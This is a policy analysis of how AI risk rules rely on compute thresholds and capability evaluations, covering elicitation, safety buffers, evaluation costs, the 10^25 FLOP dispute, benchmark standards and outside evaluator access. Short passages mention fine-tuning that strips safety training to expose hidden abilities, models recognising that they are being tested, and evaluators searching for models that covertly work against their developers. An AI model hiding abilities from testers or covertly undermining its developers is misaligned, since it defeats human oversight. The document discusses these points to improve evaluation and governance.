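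Extra inference compute helped less than the AlphaCode result might suggest. Voting among many answers did not improve the biology scores. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level hacking puzzle to solve 75% of them. Somebody looking for flaws in a private copy of open-source code could make that many attempts, but hundreds of failed attempts on a live system would probably attract attention.

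According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that the model had not reached High in either area. The tests contributed to the decision to release it.

A factor of 5 to 20 therefore does not apply to every finished model. The 2023 estimates mostly compared enhanced models with models that had little or no enhancement, whereas gpt-oss had already received much of the available benefit. The large gain came where safety training had hidden an ability.

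However, the study measured what a capable team could do with 2025 methods. Wallace and colleagues had fairly small specialist datasets and simple scaffolding, and they did not put back the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the pretraining data. Someone who wanted to misuse gpt-oss today could also train it on the outputs of much stronger models. OpenAI can't now reverse its decision to release the model, because people already have the weights.

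OpenAI also asked how much the release would add to what was already available. On most biology tests, some other open model scored about as well as gpt-oss. The researchers fine-tuned only their own model, so they probably underestimated the others, and gpt-oss may have added even less than the scores suggest. But this kind of comparison is risky as a standing rule because, as Wallace and colleagues acknowledge, a series of releases, each only slightly better than the last, could reach a dangerous level.

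### Safety buffers

Davidson and colleagues suggest adding a safety margin by lowering the success rate that counts as passing a task, or the number of tasks a model has to pass. In 2023 Anthropic did both, counting a task as passed if the model succeeded 10% of the time and treating the threshold as met if the model passed half the tasks.

Regulators can build a margin into compute thresholds too. Heim and Koessler suggest about an order of magnitude, so a regulator worried about models at 10^25 would set the threshold at 10^24. That would cover a typical enhancement from the 2023 survey but might not cover two, since two enhancements worth a factor of 5 each would give a factor of 25 if their gains multiplied in full.

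It is hard to show that a buffer is as large as intended. Anthropic's first policy called for a buffer large enough to cover a sixfold increase in scale. In a review a year later, Anthropic said that its tests in one area had not been designed to show this, and that its methods couldn't predict the size of the buffer with confidence. It had relied on observation and rough predictions. The company thought the danger was small because abilities were then improving fairly smoothly with scale, but a buffer matters most when abilities improve unevenly.

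The right buffer size also depends on whether the developer can still intervene. A company that serves a model online can watch for misuse, restrict a feature or withdraw the model, so Davidson and colleagues think it may need a smaller buffer. With open weights, the buffer has to remain large enough for as long as anyone keeps a copy.

### When to test again

Anthropic originally required new tests every three months. It once finished a round three days late, and in October 2024 it extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. Its review also found that some tests had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or choosing the best of several attempts.

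From then until February 2026, Anthropic's policy required a full assessment after either of two triggers. One was a fourfold rise in effective compute, meaning training compute adjusted for better algorithms, over the last fully tested model. The other was six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation. If compute grows fourfold a year and algorithms improve threefold, effective compute grows twelvefold a year and rises fourfold in about seven months. At those rates, new models would have met the two triggers after similar intervals. The second trigger mattered more for an old model, because its compute no longer changed but people kept finding better ways to use it.

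OpenAI's first framework, in 2023, called for testing at every doubling of effective compute, which would be about every three months at the same rates. The 2025 version relies more on events to trigger testing, such as a new frontier model or a decision to allow fine-tuning or publish the weights. This approach suits a release like gpt-oss well, because publishing the weights changes the risk even though the model stays the same.

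Anthropic's current policy, in force since July 2026, has no compute multiple. Anthropic promises a risk report every three to six months covering all its publicly deployed models, and a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. The reports have to include test results for each model, but the policy doesn't explicitly require new tests of old models. Better scaffolding could therefore make last year's results obsolete without anyone rerunning the tests.

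Heim and Koessler would retest enhanced models periodically and whenever an enhanced version amounts to a new model family. They consider it impractical to retest after every small change. This seems a sensible compromise for the original developer, but it leaves a gap when someone else modifies an open model. The developer may never hear about the modification, and the modifier may lack the money or skill to test the model properly.

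### Use inside the company

Developers often use a model themselves for weeks before they sell it. During that time someone can steal it, and it may already be writing code or helping to train its successor. A rule that requires test results only at release does not cover this period, whereas the compute figure is available throughout. Ansari cites a legal analysis which concludes that the EU's AI Act covers internal use with only narrow exceptions, but adds that nobody has worked out in detail how the Act's duties apply to such use.

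Anthropic's policy requires an analysis within 30 days of the company determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than the models it has already analysed. Because the 30 days start with that determination, not when employees start using the model, a slow assessment would delay the deadline. The company's regular risk reports must also cover any internal model that it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research and that poses significantly more risk than earlier models.

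### Acting on expected models

The same policy has a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. One way to meet it is for Anthropic to "observe or expect" a doubling in the rate of progress, with automated research as a plausible main cause. Doubling means two years' progress in one, so if effective compute would otherwise grow ninefold in a year, it would have to grow 81-fold.

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic did not consider the threshold met. Webull, an investing platform, reports that the company was less sure of this than before because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate, meaning they no longer registered improvements. According to the Chinese news report *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛* (杨, 2026), the company told investors on 2 November that it might soon meet the threshold, though it had not judged any current model to exceed it.

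Eight days later Anthropic said it had met the threshold. The filing, quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), based the decision on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, had said with some uncertainty that this model did not meet the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since the system card is about a single model and the filing is about the direction of the company's research.

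So a capability threshold can take effect before the model that crosses it exists, much as a compute threshold can. The case for this is strong here because some of the precautions take a long time. Anthropic's plans for this threshold include experimental security projects and complete logs of its critical AI development work. It had started the security projects by April, and it could hardly have completed them in the few weeks between testing a model and releasing it.

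However, the forecast rests on Anthropic's judgement. Outsiders can check a planned training run against an order for chips, but they have little evidence for checking a company's expectations about its next model. Anthropic also made the statement while preparing to sell shares. 杨 notes that such disclosures warn investors about possible safety constraints and also help the company emphasise its technical lead.

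The policy also leaves some consequences unclear. It requires outside review of a heavily redacted risk report if the report covers a model that crosses this threshold. Anthropic has said that its progress meets the threshold but its newest released model does not, so the requirement may not apply until a later model meets it. If the expected doubling never happens, Anthropic will have taken some expensive precautions early. If it had waited for a model that clearly met the threshold, that model might already have been doing much of the company's research.

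## What does each measure cost, and who bears it?

A developer can usually work out a model's training compute from records it already keeps, which takes some staff time. A capability evaluation can cost from a few thousand dollars to several million, depending mostly on how many people take part and how much computation the model gets. Developers pay most of these bills, but the public bears the harm if a rule exempts a model that turns out to be dangerous.

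### The cost of a compute count

A firm whose model took 10^23 FLOP to train needs only one multiplication to see that it is far below every general threshold. A firm near the threshold may also need to trace the computation behind its synthetic data and ask a lawyer which parts count, but this would probably take a few people only weeks.

Publishing a model's training compute can burden a lab more than calculating it. Leading labs usually keep the figure secret for competitive reasons, and IT之家 reports that Sam McCandlish of Anthropic acknowledged a competitive downside to his December disclosure about Claude. Reporting the figure confidentially to a regulator avoids most of that downside.

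### The cost of an evaluation

Ordinary benchmarks are cheap to run. Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares models, told TechCrunch in April 2025 that running OpenAI's o1 on seven benchmarks had cost $2,767. Agent tests need more computation because the model works through many steps. Later that year, Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard project reported spending about $40,000 on 21,730 agent runs across nine models and nine benchmarks, or less than $2 a run. Neither total includes the work of writing the questions and checking the answers.

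Tests for dangerous capabilities cost more per attempt because testers give the model a larger budget. An attempt at Anthropic's RNA design task can use about $50 worth of tokens, so the 299 straight failures needed to rule out a 1% success rate would cost about $15,000. Ruling out a 0.1% rate would cost about $150,000. If testers instead allowed $10,000 of computing per attempt, the most that Anthropic's protein design project could spend on a target, ruling out those rates would cost about $3 million and $30 million. Hardly anyone would pay that much, which is one reason low scores remain hard to interpret.

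The other large cost is people's time. For the exercises below, which were described earlier, the hours are upper limits, and the pay rates of $200 an hour for specialists and $25 for novices are assumptions.

| Exercise | Hours of participants' time | Cost at the assumed rate |
|---|---|---|
| Human baseline for RNA design, 57 people | 171 | $34,000 |
| Two biology and chemistry scenarios for Claude Mythos 5.2, 32 people | 512 | $102,000 |
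| Laboratory trial with novices, 153 people | 23,868 | $597,000 |

None of these costs includes pay for the staff who designed the tasks and graded the results. The laboratory trial also needed a working laboratory, materials and supervisors for eight weeks. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate, the trial would have needed about 320 people in each group. At the same rate of pay, participants' time alone would have cost about $2.5 million.

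Testers can spread some of these costs over many models. If a set of tasks costs $2 million to design and ten developers use it, each developer's share is $200,000. Human baselines also stay useful for a while. An uplift trial is harder to reuse, because it measures how much one generation of models helped.

Outside evaluators also need access to the model, often to its helpful-only version, which the developer has to keep from leaking. In its *Advanced AI Framework*, a set of proposals for governments, Anthropic (2026) says that evaluators with such access should have security that matches the sensitivity of that access. That security could be a substantial expense for a small nonprofit.

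Delay can cost more than all of this. METR had ten business days with Claude Opus 5.5. If a new model would bring in an extra $5 million a day (an invented figure), delaying its release by those two calendar weeks would cost the developer about $70 million in revenue. Developers can avoid much of the delay by testing early snapshots while they prepare the release, but they then learn less about the final version.

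How burdensome an evaluation's cost is depends on the company's budget. A chart by R&D World puts Anthropic's research and development spending at $9.74 billion for the first half of 2026, or about $54 million a day. At that rate, a $1 million evaluation would equal less than half an hour of spending. The same evaluation would take 5% of the annual budget of a start-up that spends $20 million a year.

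### When a cheap filter pays

Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* (autumn 2024) argues that without a compute threshold, every new model would need an expensive evaluation, which would put many start-ups out of business and mostly examine models that nobody expects to be dangerous. Because compute costs money, a threshold leaves the testing to companies that can afford it.

Invented numbers show when this argument holds. Suppose developers release 100 models, and a compute threshold exempts 90 of them. If an evaluation costs $1 million, the threshold saves $90 million. It is worthwhile if

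exempt models × cost per evaluation > dangerous models missed × expected harm from each

Here "expected harm" means only the harm that an evaluation would have prevented. Suppose that five of the 100 models are dangerous and that each one the threshold misses has a 10% chance of causing $1 billion of this harm. The expected harm is then $100 million per missed model. The table shows the threshold's net benefit, in millions of dollars, for different evaluation costs and different shares of dangerous models missed.

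| Cost per evaluation | Misses 2% (0.1 models) | Misses 20% (1 model) | Misses 60% (3 models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | −1 | −91 | −291 |
| $1 million | +80 | −10 | −210 |
| $5 million | +440 | +350 | +150 |

At $1 million per evaluation, the filter is worth using only if fewer than about one in 100 exempt models is dangerous. A rate that low was easy to believe in 2024, when the models with the most compute were consistently the strongest, but it is harder to believe for a 10^26 threshold now that some frontier models fall below it. Cheaper evaluations also weaken the case for a filter, because skipping them saves less money.

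The expected harm is the least certain number in this calculation, but it matters as much as the others. If it were $1 billion per missed model, a $1 million evaluation would be worthwhile even if only one exempt model in 1,000 were dangerous. Developers keep the savings from an exemption, while the victims of a cyberattack or an epidemic would mostly be people who had no say in setting the threshold.

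A regulator could also use inexpensive benchmarks to decide which models need a full evaluation. Suppose the 90 exempt developers each spend $3,000 on benchmarks, roughly what the o1 run cost, and ten of the models then get a full evaluation because of their results. The total cost is about $10.3 million. If the threshold had missed one dangerous model, and the benchmarks had an even chance of flagging it, the extra step would prevent $50 million of expected harm. Transformer's objection is strong against fully evaluating every model, but a $3,000 test would not ruin a start-up that can afford to train a model.

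### How many models do the thresholds cover?

A fixed threshold covers more models each year because computation gets cheaper and companies buy more of it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a 2025 forecast by Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning, uses an estimate that the number of AI chips grows 1.35-fold a year and each chip's efficiency grows 1.65-fold. Together these multiply the available computation by about 2.25 a year. The share used for AI also grows 1.5-fold, so the computation used for AI grows 3.4-fold a year.

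The compute used to train notable models had grown faster, at 6.3-fold a year. Kumar and Manning gave the lower estimate three times as much weight, which produced 4.1-fold a year. They then assumed that 40% of this compute would go to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028, and that it would be split between large and small models as it was from 2017 to 2023.

| | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP |
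|---|---|---|
| Estimate for April 2025 | About 30 | 2 |
| Median forecast for end of 2028 | 165 | 81 |
| 90% range for end of 2028 | 103–306 | 45–148 |

The forecast counts models rather than companies, and one company may have many models. Some will never come under American or European rules because their developers offer them only in China. But the database behind the forecast includes only notable models, so it misses some others, particularly those well below the frontier.

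It is hard to tell whether the forecast is on track. Epoch AI lists 33 models above 10^25, which is less than half of the 77 or so that the forecast implies for the end of 2026 and barely above the figure for April 2025. But the list may omit models whose developers disclose nothing about their training, so the gap is weak evidence that growth has slowed.

McCandlish said that outsiders had generally overestimated the compute behind Claude. If they have made the same mistake about other companies, estimates put too many models above 10^26, and the forecast of 81 may be too high. The forecast of 165 for the lower threshold is less affected, because a Claude model at 6 × 10^25 is still above that threshold.

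The forecast also includes a threshold that moves with the frontier, covering any model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far. Under this threshold, the median forecast is a steady 14 to 16 new models a year, which would keep the regulator's workload stable. But as training becomes more efficient, a model that was dangerous enough to examine one year would be exempt a few years later, just because somebody else had trained a bigger one. Developers would also need to know the size of the largest run, which is usually secret.

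Cheaper computation also changes who bears the cost. At the optimistic 2024 price used earlier, the chip time for 10^25 FLOP cost about $7 million, so a $1 million evaluation would have added about 14%. If the price per operation fell as fast as chip efficiency rises, the same run would cost about $2.6 million in 2026 and less than $1 million in 2028, when the evaluation could cost more than the final training run. Transformer's claim that only rich companies have to comply depends on its assumption that the threshold would slowly rise. If the threshold doesn't rise, the claim becomes less true every year.

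### The dispute over 10^25

This is roughly what Anthropic and David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, have been arguing about since October. Anthropic's June framework would require developers of models above 10^25 FLOP to test for catastrophic risks, publish the results, engage an independent evaluator and maintain strong security. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the company then took a confidential draft bill to lawmakers, and a spokesperson said the bill represented the framework's proposals.

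In a post on 17 October, quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), Sacks replied that some of the ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that the bill "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his argument on 30 November that the threshold is about 100 times below the roughly 10^27 FLOP of leading models, so it would bring in developers of much less capable systems. He also argued that established companies could absorb the costs more easily than their smaller rivals.

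The point about fixed costs is right. It applies to nearly any safety rule, and most strongly to rules that cover companies of every size. The factor of 100 is less convincing. If most Claude models released this year used less than 10^26 FLOP, then some of the most capable models in the world used less than ten times 10^25 FLOP, and a model in that range can't be presumed harmless because of its size.

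Anthropic replies that the lower threshold would burden Anthropic itself the most. According to IT之家, McCandlish reasoned that the company can't see its competitors' training data but believes it trains more efficiently than they do, so more of its models fall between the two thresholds. McCandlish also said that relying on 10^26 alone had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, outside the rules.

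The claim about efficiency is plausible, but outsiders can't check it without the other companies' figures. It also doesn't address Sacks's complaint, which is about small companies. Anthropic could have more newly covered models than any large rival and still afford compliance more easily than a start-up with one such model.

### Would revenue and spending conditions protect small companies?

The better answer to Sacks is the framework's definition of a covered developer. A company is covered only if it trains models above 10^25 FLOP and either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A start-up with a 10^25 FLOP model, $50 million in revenue and $200 million in research spending would have no duties under the framework.

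*Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* (The Next Web, 2026) expects these conditions to cover Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and potentially Meta. *一份秘密草案背后，AI巨头的野心藏不住了* (陈, 2026), a Chinese commentary on the draft bill, lists the same five companies and places most model start-ups outside the conditions. Both lists may be too short. Amazon and Microsoft almost certainly spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research, so either would qualify by training a large enough model.

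That is far from most of Silicon Valley. But Sacks may have been objecting to the bill's wording, and its full text was not public when he first wrote. If the bill keeps the framework's conditions, his objection is mainly about the word "eventually".

It has some force there. The $500 million figure would rise with inflation, but AI revenue is growing far faster than prices. Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* cites an estimate of about $175 billion in annual revenue for the whole generative AI industry in June 2026, so $500 million is only 0.3% of the total. In late 2025, every dedicated model developer other than OpenAI and Anthropic had revenue below $1 billion a year. A developer whose revenue was $300 million a year then and has since doubled would now be over $500 million. A company with $100 million in annual revenue that doubles every year would reach the threshold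 in a little over two years.

Still, a company with $500 million in revenue can afford a $1 million evaluation, which is 0.2% of its sales. Under the framework, a government agency is also meant to review the criteria at least once a year, and it could recommend raising the figures if they began to cover companies that pose little risk. 陈 argues that the rules favour established companies and make it extremely expensive for latecomers to enter. That seems overstated, because the rules cost newcomers nothing until they are large, though all the duties would then apply at once.

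Revenue is hard to measure consistently. Epoch AI notes that when customers buy access to a model through a cloud platform, OpenAI counts only the share it receives, while Anthropic counts the whole payment. Suppose customers pay $600 million for a start-up's model this way and the platform keeps 30%. The start-up's revenue is $600 million by Anthropic's method and $420 million by OpenAI's, so whether the rules apply depends on the accounting method. A statute would have to specify which method to use. The spending condition helps cover companies such as Meta, which earns most of its money from advertising and might report little "AI-derived" revenue.

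Transformer objects that spending and user numbers track a model's performance even less well than compute does, and that regulators can often measure them only after release. Both points count against using money in place of compute. But Anthropic's proposal uses financial conditions to identify who can pay, and a company's revenue for last year is known before it releases this year's model.

The more serious problem is that a small company can make a dangerous model. If small companies made five of the ten models above the compute threshold in the invented example, exempting those five would save $5 million. But if even one had dangerous capabilities, the expected harm would be $100 million. The exemption is worthwhile only if fewer than one in 100 such models is dangerous, which is a strong assumption about models singled out by the compute threshold as the most likely to be dangerous.

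A regulator could keep small companies in scope and have somebody else pay for the tests. Anthropic's framework suggests funding evaluators with government money or a common industry fund, mainly to keep them financially independent of the companies they assess. According to Bot Mutiny, the draft bill lets labs pay their own evaluators as long as the payment doesn't depend on the results. For the largest companies, the choice mostly affects the evaluators' independence, but a common fund could also spare a start-up with a 10^25 model most of the cost that Sacks is worried about, and the public would still find out what the model can do.

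## How standardised are capability evaluations, and can outsiders check either measure?

People can use the result of a capability test only if they know how the testers got it. Developers use some of the same public benchmarks and testing practices, but no standard specifies which tasks to set, how hard to try to draw out the model's capabilities, or what score is too high.

| Part of the evaluation | Mostly agreed | Left to each developer |
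|---|---|---|
| Tasks | A few public benchmarks, mainly of knowledge | Private tasks, and which dangers to test for |
| Setup | Agents should have tools | Which tools, how much memory, what time and token limits |
| Elicitation | Refusals shouldn't hide an ability | How much fine-tuning to do and when to stop |
| Scoring | The right answers to closed questions | Graders, marking schemes, one attempt or the best of several |
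| Pass mark | Rough descriptions of the worst dangers | The evidence that counts as crossing a threshold |
| Report | A system card at release | Which results to publish, and in how much detail |

Small choices in the right-hand column can reverse a decision. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of solving each task on any one attempt. A developer that counts single attempts will report about 30%. Another that allows five independent attempts and counts the best will report about 83%. If both developers' policies require added safeguards at 50%, only the second will add them.

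Pass marks are even less settled. OpenAI's "High" level for biology and Anthropic's CB-1 describe roughly the same danger, a novice making a known weapon, but neither definition includes a test or a score. Companies can also change their thresholds. Anthropic's August risk report lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and novel weapons.

### One model, two scores

The reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 consists of simple two-dimensional games whose rules and goals a model has to work out by playing. In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard setup and 100% with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. Mowshowitz quoted both scores in a commentary on the model, and ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, verified them.

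The source of such a gap is easier to see with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the company's surprise when the model, which had solved open problems in mathematics, officially scored 7.8%. The standard setup deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so it had to interpret the game again each turn. It could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the setup also began dropping the oldest messages.

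OpenAI reran the public games with two settings it uses in its own products. One kept the model's reasoning, and the other summarised a long record instead of cutting it off. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

OpenAI prefers higher scores for its models, but ARC Prize found a similar gap when it tested the next generation itself. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives that model's best scores on hidden games as 62.7% with the standard setup and 99.9% with the adapted one. The higher score also cost less, at about $19,000 against $26,000.

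How long the model reasoned affected its score much more on the standard setup than on the adapted one. GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% at low effort and 62.7% at maximum effort on the standard setup, but between 96.7% and 99.9% at every effort level on the adapted one. A tester who used only the standard setup at low effort could have published a score of 17.5% for a model capable of getting nearly everything right. Low effort didn't save money on the standard setup, where that run cost about $38,000.

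ARC Prize will keep reporting both results because they measure different things. The standard setup compares models from different companies under the same minimal conditions. The adapted setup tests how well a model performs with the memory features its developer built for it. The adapted score is usually better for decisions about safeguards, since people who misuse a model through the developer's product get those features too. But if every company uses its own setup, a difference between two scores may come from the setups rather than the models.

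Human baselines can also be set under different conditions from the model's test. In a third setup, GPT-6 Astra could run code, and it wrote its own map readers, planners and a maze solver. The people who set the human baseline had neither a code interpreter nor a scratch pad, so ARC Prize treats the model's results in this setup as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

### Do benchmarks measure what they claim to?

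Two testers could use an identical setup and still measure the wrong thing. A benchmark has construct validity if its score reflects the ability it is supposed to measure. In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences for construct validity.

Only 16% of the benchmarks used statistical methods to compare models. About half tried to measure something abstract, such as reasoning or harmlessness, without a clear and widely accepted definition. About 27% used questions that were convenient to collect, such as exam questions. An exam taken without calculators uses numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on it may not predict how well the model handles harder numbers.

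The missing statistics matter most when scores are close. A model that gets 60 out of 100 questions right may be no better than one that gets 50. If the answers are independent, two equally able models scoring in that range would differ by at least 10 questions about one time in six.

Few of the 445 benchmarks tested dangerous abilities, and many of the tests that companies rely on for safety decisions aren't public. Those private tests may be better, since companies spend more on them and can hire specialists to write the questions, but outsiders can't review them in the same way to find out.

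### Who is writing the standards?

Most of the current efforts cover how to run or report a test. Hardly any of them say what result is acceptable.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the federal standards agency NIST, tests some models under voluntary agreements with developers. In January 2026 it published draft guidance on automated benchmark tests, which is also voluntary. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reported in April that CAISI was about to get a new director.

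The UK AI Security Institute has probably done more than any other body to standardise how evaluations are set up, by releasing Inspect, its free software for running them. Two teams that use the same Inspect test start from the same code, although they can still choose different tools, budgets and prompts. The institute also belongs to an international network, founded in 2024, that compares methods and runs joint tests.

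In Europe, the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing technical standards for the AI Act, but these cover high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. For general-purpose models, the main document is the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act. The Code asks signatories to elicit a model's capabilities as well as a realistic misuser could and, in most cases, to use independent outside evaluators. It also asks them to give evaluators enough time and suggests at least 20 business days for most risks, whereas METR had ten to evaluate Claude Opus 5.5.

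The Code leaves the choice of tasks and pass marks to the developer, and California's SB 53 takes a similar approach. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing the law, that it leaves companies to design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check the claims. They add that California still needs to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem", the people and organisations that could do the checking.

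The Frontier Model Forum publishes reports on how its members test for dangerous abilities. It can spread good practice quickly because its members run most of the tests. But it can't compel developers to adopt that practice, and its members have no obvious reason to agree on a pass mark that one of them would fail.

STREAM, a reporting standard that McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues proposed in 2025, lists what developers should disclose about their chemical and biological benchmarks. This includes how each test relates to a threat, how the testers elicited the model's ability, how they scored the answers and how people did on the same test. A company could follow STREAM fully and still use a weak test, but readers would have a good chance of noticing.

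### What happened when institutes tested together

In 2025 the international network ran a joint exercise, led by Singapore, to test whether the safeguards of two open-weight models held up in ten languages. Participants from countries including Japan, Kenya, France and the UK gave the models more than 6,000 translated prompts. Human reviewers and another AI model both graded the answers.

The safeguards appeared stronger in some languages and for some kinds of harm than for others. This may reflect real differences between languages, but some of the variation could have come from the grading, because the AI grader's reliability, judged against human reviewers, also varied. The participants concluded that they needed better translations, more thoroughly tested instructions for the AI grader and clearer guidelines for the human reviewers. Because the teams largely worked in different languages,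 the exercise couldn't show whether two teams running the same test in the same language would get the same score.

It was also mainly a test of safeguards. If institutes that share prompts and models struggle to grade whether an answer is harmful, they would probably find it harder to agree whether a plan for a 16-hour biology project is feasible.

That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models. According to VentureBeat, reasoning models generally resisted attempts to get around their safeguards. In its tests, Anthropic found OpenAI's o3 better aligned than its own Claude Opus 4, which is some evidence that the testers weren't favouring their employer. Because the companies used different tests, one company's results could not precisely confirm or contradict the other's. Anthropic said that designing such test scenarios involves "an enormous number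 of degrees of freedom" and that no single team could explore them all.

### Fixed tests and adaptive tests

If every developer had to run the same questions in the same setup, their results would be easy to compare. But the questions would leak into training data, or developers would tune their models to that style of problem, and scores would rise without a matching improvement in the ability the test was meant to measure.

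Test-makers can slow this down by hiding the questions. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) says the organisation reports top scores only on its semi-private and private task sets. Keeping questions entirely secret is hard when the model runs on its developer's servers, because the tester has to send the questions there. The classified cyber benchmark in Executive Order 14409 should leak less, but outsiders can't judge its quality.

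Even if a test is kept secret, a law that named it and set a particular score could be out of date before it came into force, because models keep improving. On the standard setup of ARC-AGI-3, the official scores for OpenAI's models rose from 0.4% with GPT-5.5 to 7.8% with GPT-5.6 Sol and 62.7% with GPT-6 Astra. ARC Prize is already working out what the next benchmark should measure.

In an adaptive test, evaluators follow up on whatever looks suspicious, so a good team can find a weakness that nobody had thought to put in a benchmark. OpenAI describes its work with independent labs as "open-ended testing" in which outside teams use their own methods to reach a conclusion about a capability. For GPT-5, these tests included hacking, deception and planning laboratory work.

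Results from adaptive tests are hard to compare across models. If one team finds three serious problems in six weeks and another team, testing a different model, finds one in ten days, the first model may be more dangerous, or the first team may have found more because it was more skilled or had more time. Evaluators also can't easily rerun an adaptive test on next year's model, since they would now know where to look.

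A regulator probably needs both fixed and adaptive tests. Fixed tests suit selection, where the same rule has to apply to everyone. Adaptive tests are better for deciding whether a model is safe enough to release, where missing an ability is worse than being unable to compare results across models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, said evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access.

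### Checking a compute figure

Outsiders can check a compute figure, at least roughly, if the developer rents its chips from a cloud provider. Heim and Koessler count this as an advantage of compute thresholds.

For example, suppose Meta had rented the 16,384 H100 chips for Llama 3.1 405B and used them for 68 days. The provider's billing records would show the number of chips and the hours. Running at peak speed for 16-bit numbers, the chips could have performed at most 9.5 × 10^25 operations. At the usual 20% to 60% utilisation, the total would be between 1.9 × 10^25 and 5.7 × 10^25. If all that time went into training one model, the provider could say with some confidence that the model's training compute was above the EU threshold and below 10^26, without knowing anything about the model's design.

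The second half of that conclusion is weaker than the first. If the developer had trained with 8-bit numbers, the range would double, putting its top slightly above 10^26.

The bill also doesn't show what the chips were used for. Some of the hours may have gone to failed runs, which don't count towards the EU total, or to answering customers' questions. An auditor would need the developer's logs to check the official total under the counting rules. It would be even harder to verify Sam McCandlish's statement that most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP, because a supplier sees how many chip-hours Anthropic bought but not how it divided them among its models.

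Some large developers, including Google and Meta, train in their own data centres, so a regulator may have no outside supplier to ask how much compute they used. Checking is also harder when training is spread over many sites or providers, because no single provider sees the total. A regulator could still compare a developer's reported compute with its chip purchases, which would at least expose a large understatement.

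### Access to the model

To confirm a capability result, outsiders need the right version of the model, which the developer controls, and people who know how to test it. OpenAI reported in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025) that it had given outside testers early snapshots of its 2025 model o3 as well as the final candidates for launch. The testers included METR, Apollo Research and the American and British government institutes.

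Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final snapshot just before release is not enough. A model can do damage inside the company developing it long before then, and Apollo says that such testing could not have caught the incident involving Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on the company's monitoring and procedures, which an evaluator can't see by questioning a model. The model may also recognise that it is being tested.

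For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR assessed the risk from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning. One evaluator applied the same process to all four developers, which is about as close as anyone has come to a common standard for this kind of assessment. However, the companies had to approve what METR disclosed about them.

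Anthropic went further in October, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". Six METR staff now work in Anthropic's offices, with company equipment and many of its internal tools. Boero's French news report *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) stresses that the company can't veto what the team publishes. Anthropic can require redactions, which it says will be narrow.

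On 12 September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised employee-level access, but the company's November announcement was more limited. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors, each with an agreed subject. Apollo will look for signs that models covertly work against their developers, METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce, a nonprofit lab, will review the company's own alignment tests. Goodfire studies what happens inside a model as it trains.

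The terms of these arrangements differ in ways that affect what the public will learn. The details for OpenAI come from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), which quotes Apollo's rules on publication.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
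|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Six people for four months, within an agreed scope | Six weeks with a handful of models and selected internal tests |
| Redactions | Anthropic can require them | OpenAI can request them for confidential information, including evidence | OpenAI can request them for non-public information |
| Other limits | No veto over publication | Facts from staff conversations need OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof | No published results about internal-only models |

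Apollo's agreement doesn't let OpenAI remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo and Transluce can both tell readers when the restrictions affected their conclusions. This is important because a report that left out a subject without saying so would look like a clean result. If the report says that OpenAI refused a request for certain records, readers can draw their own conclusions.

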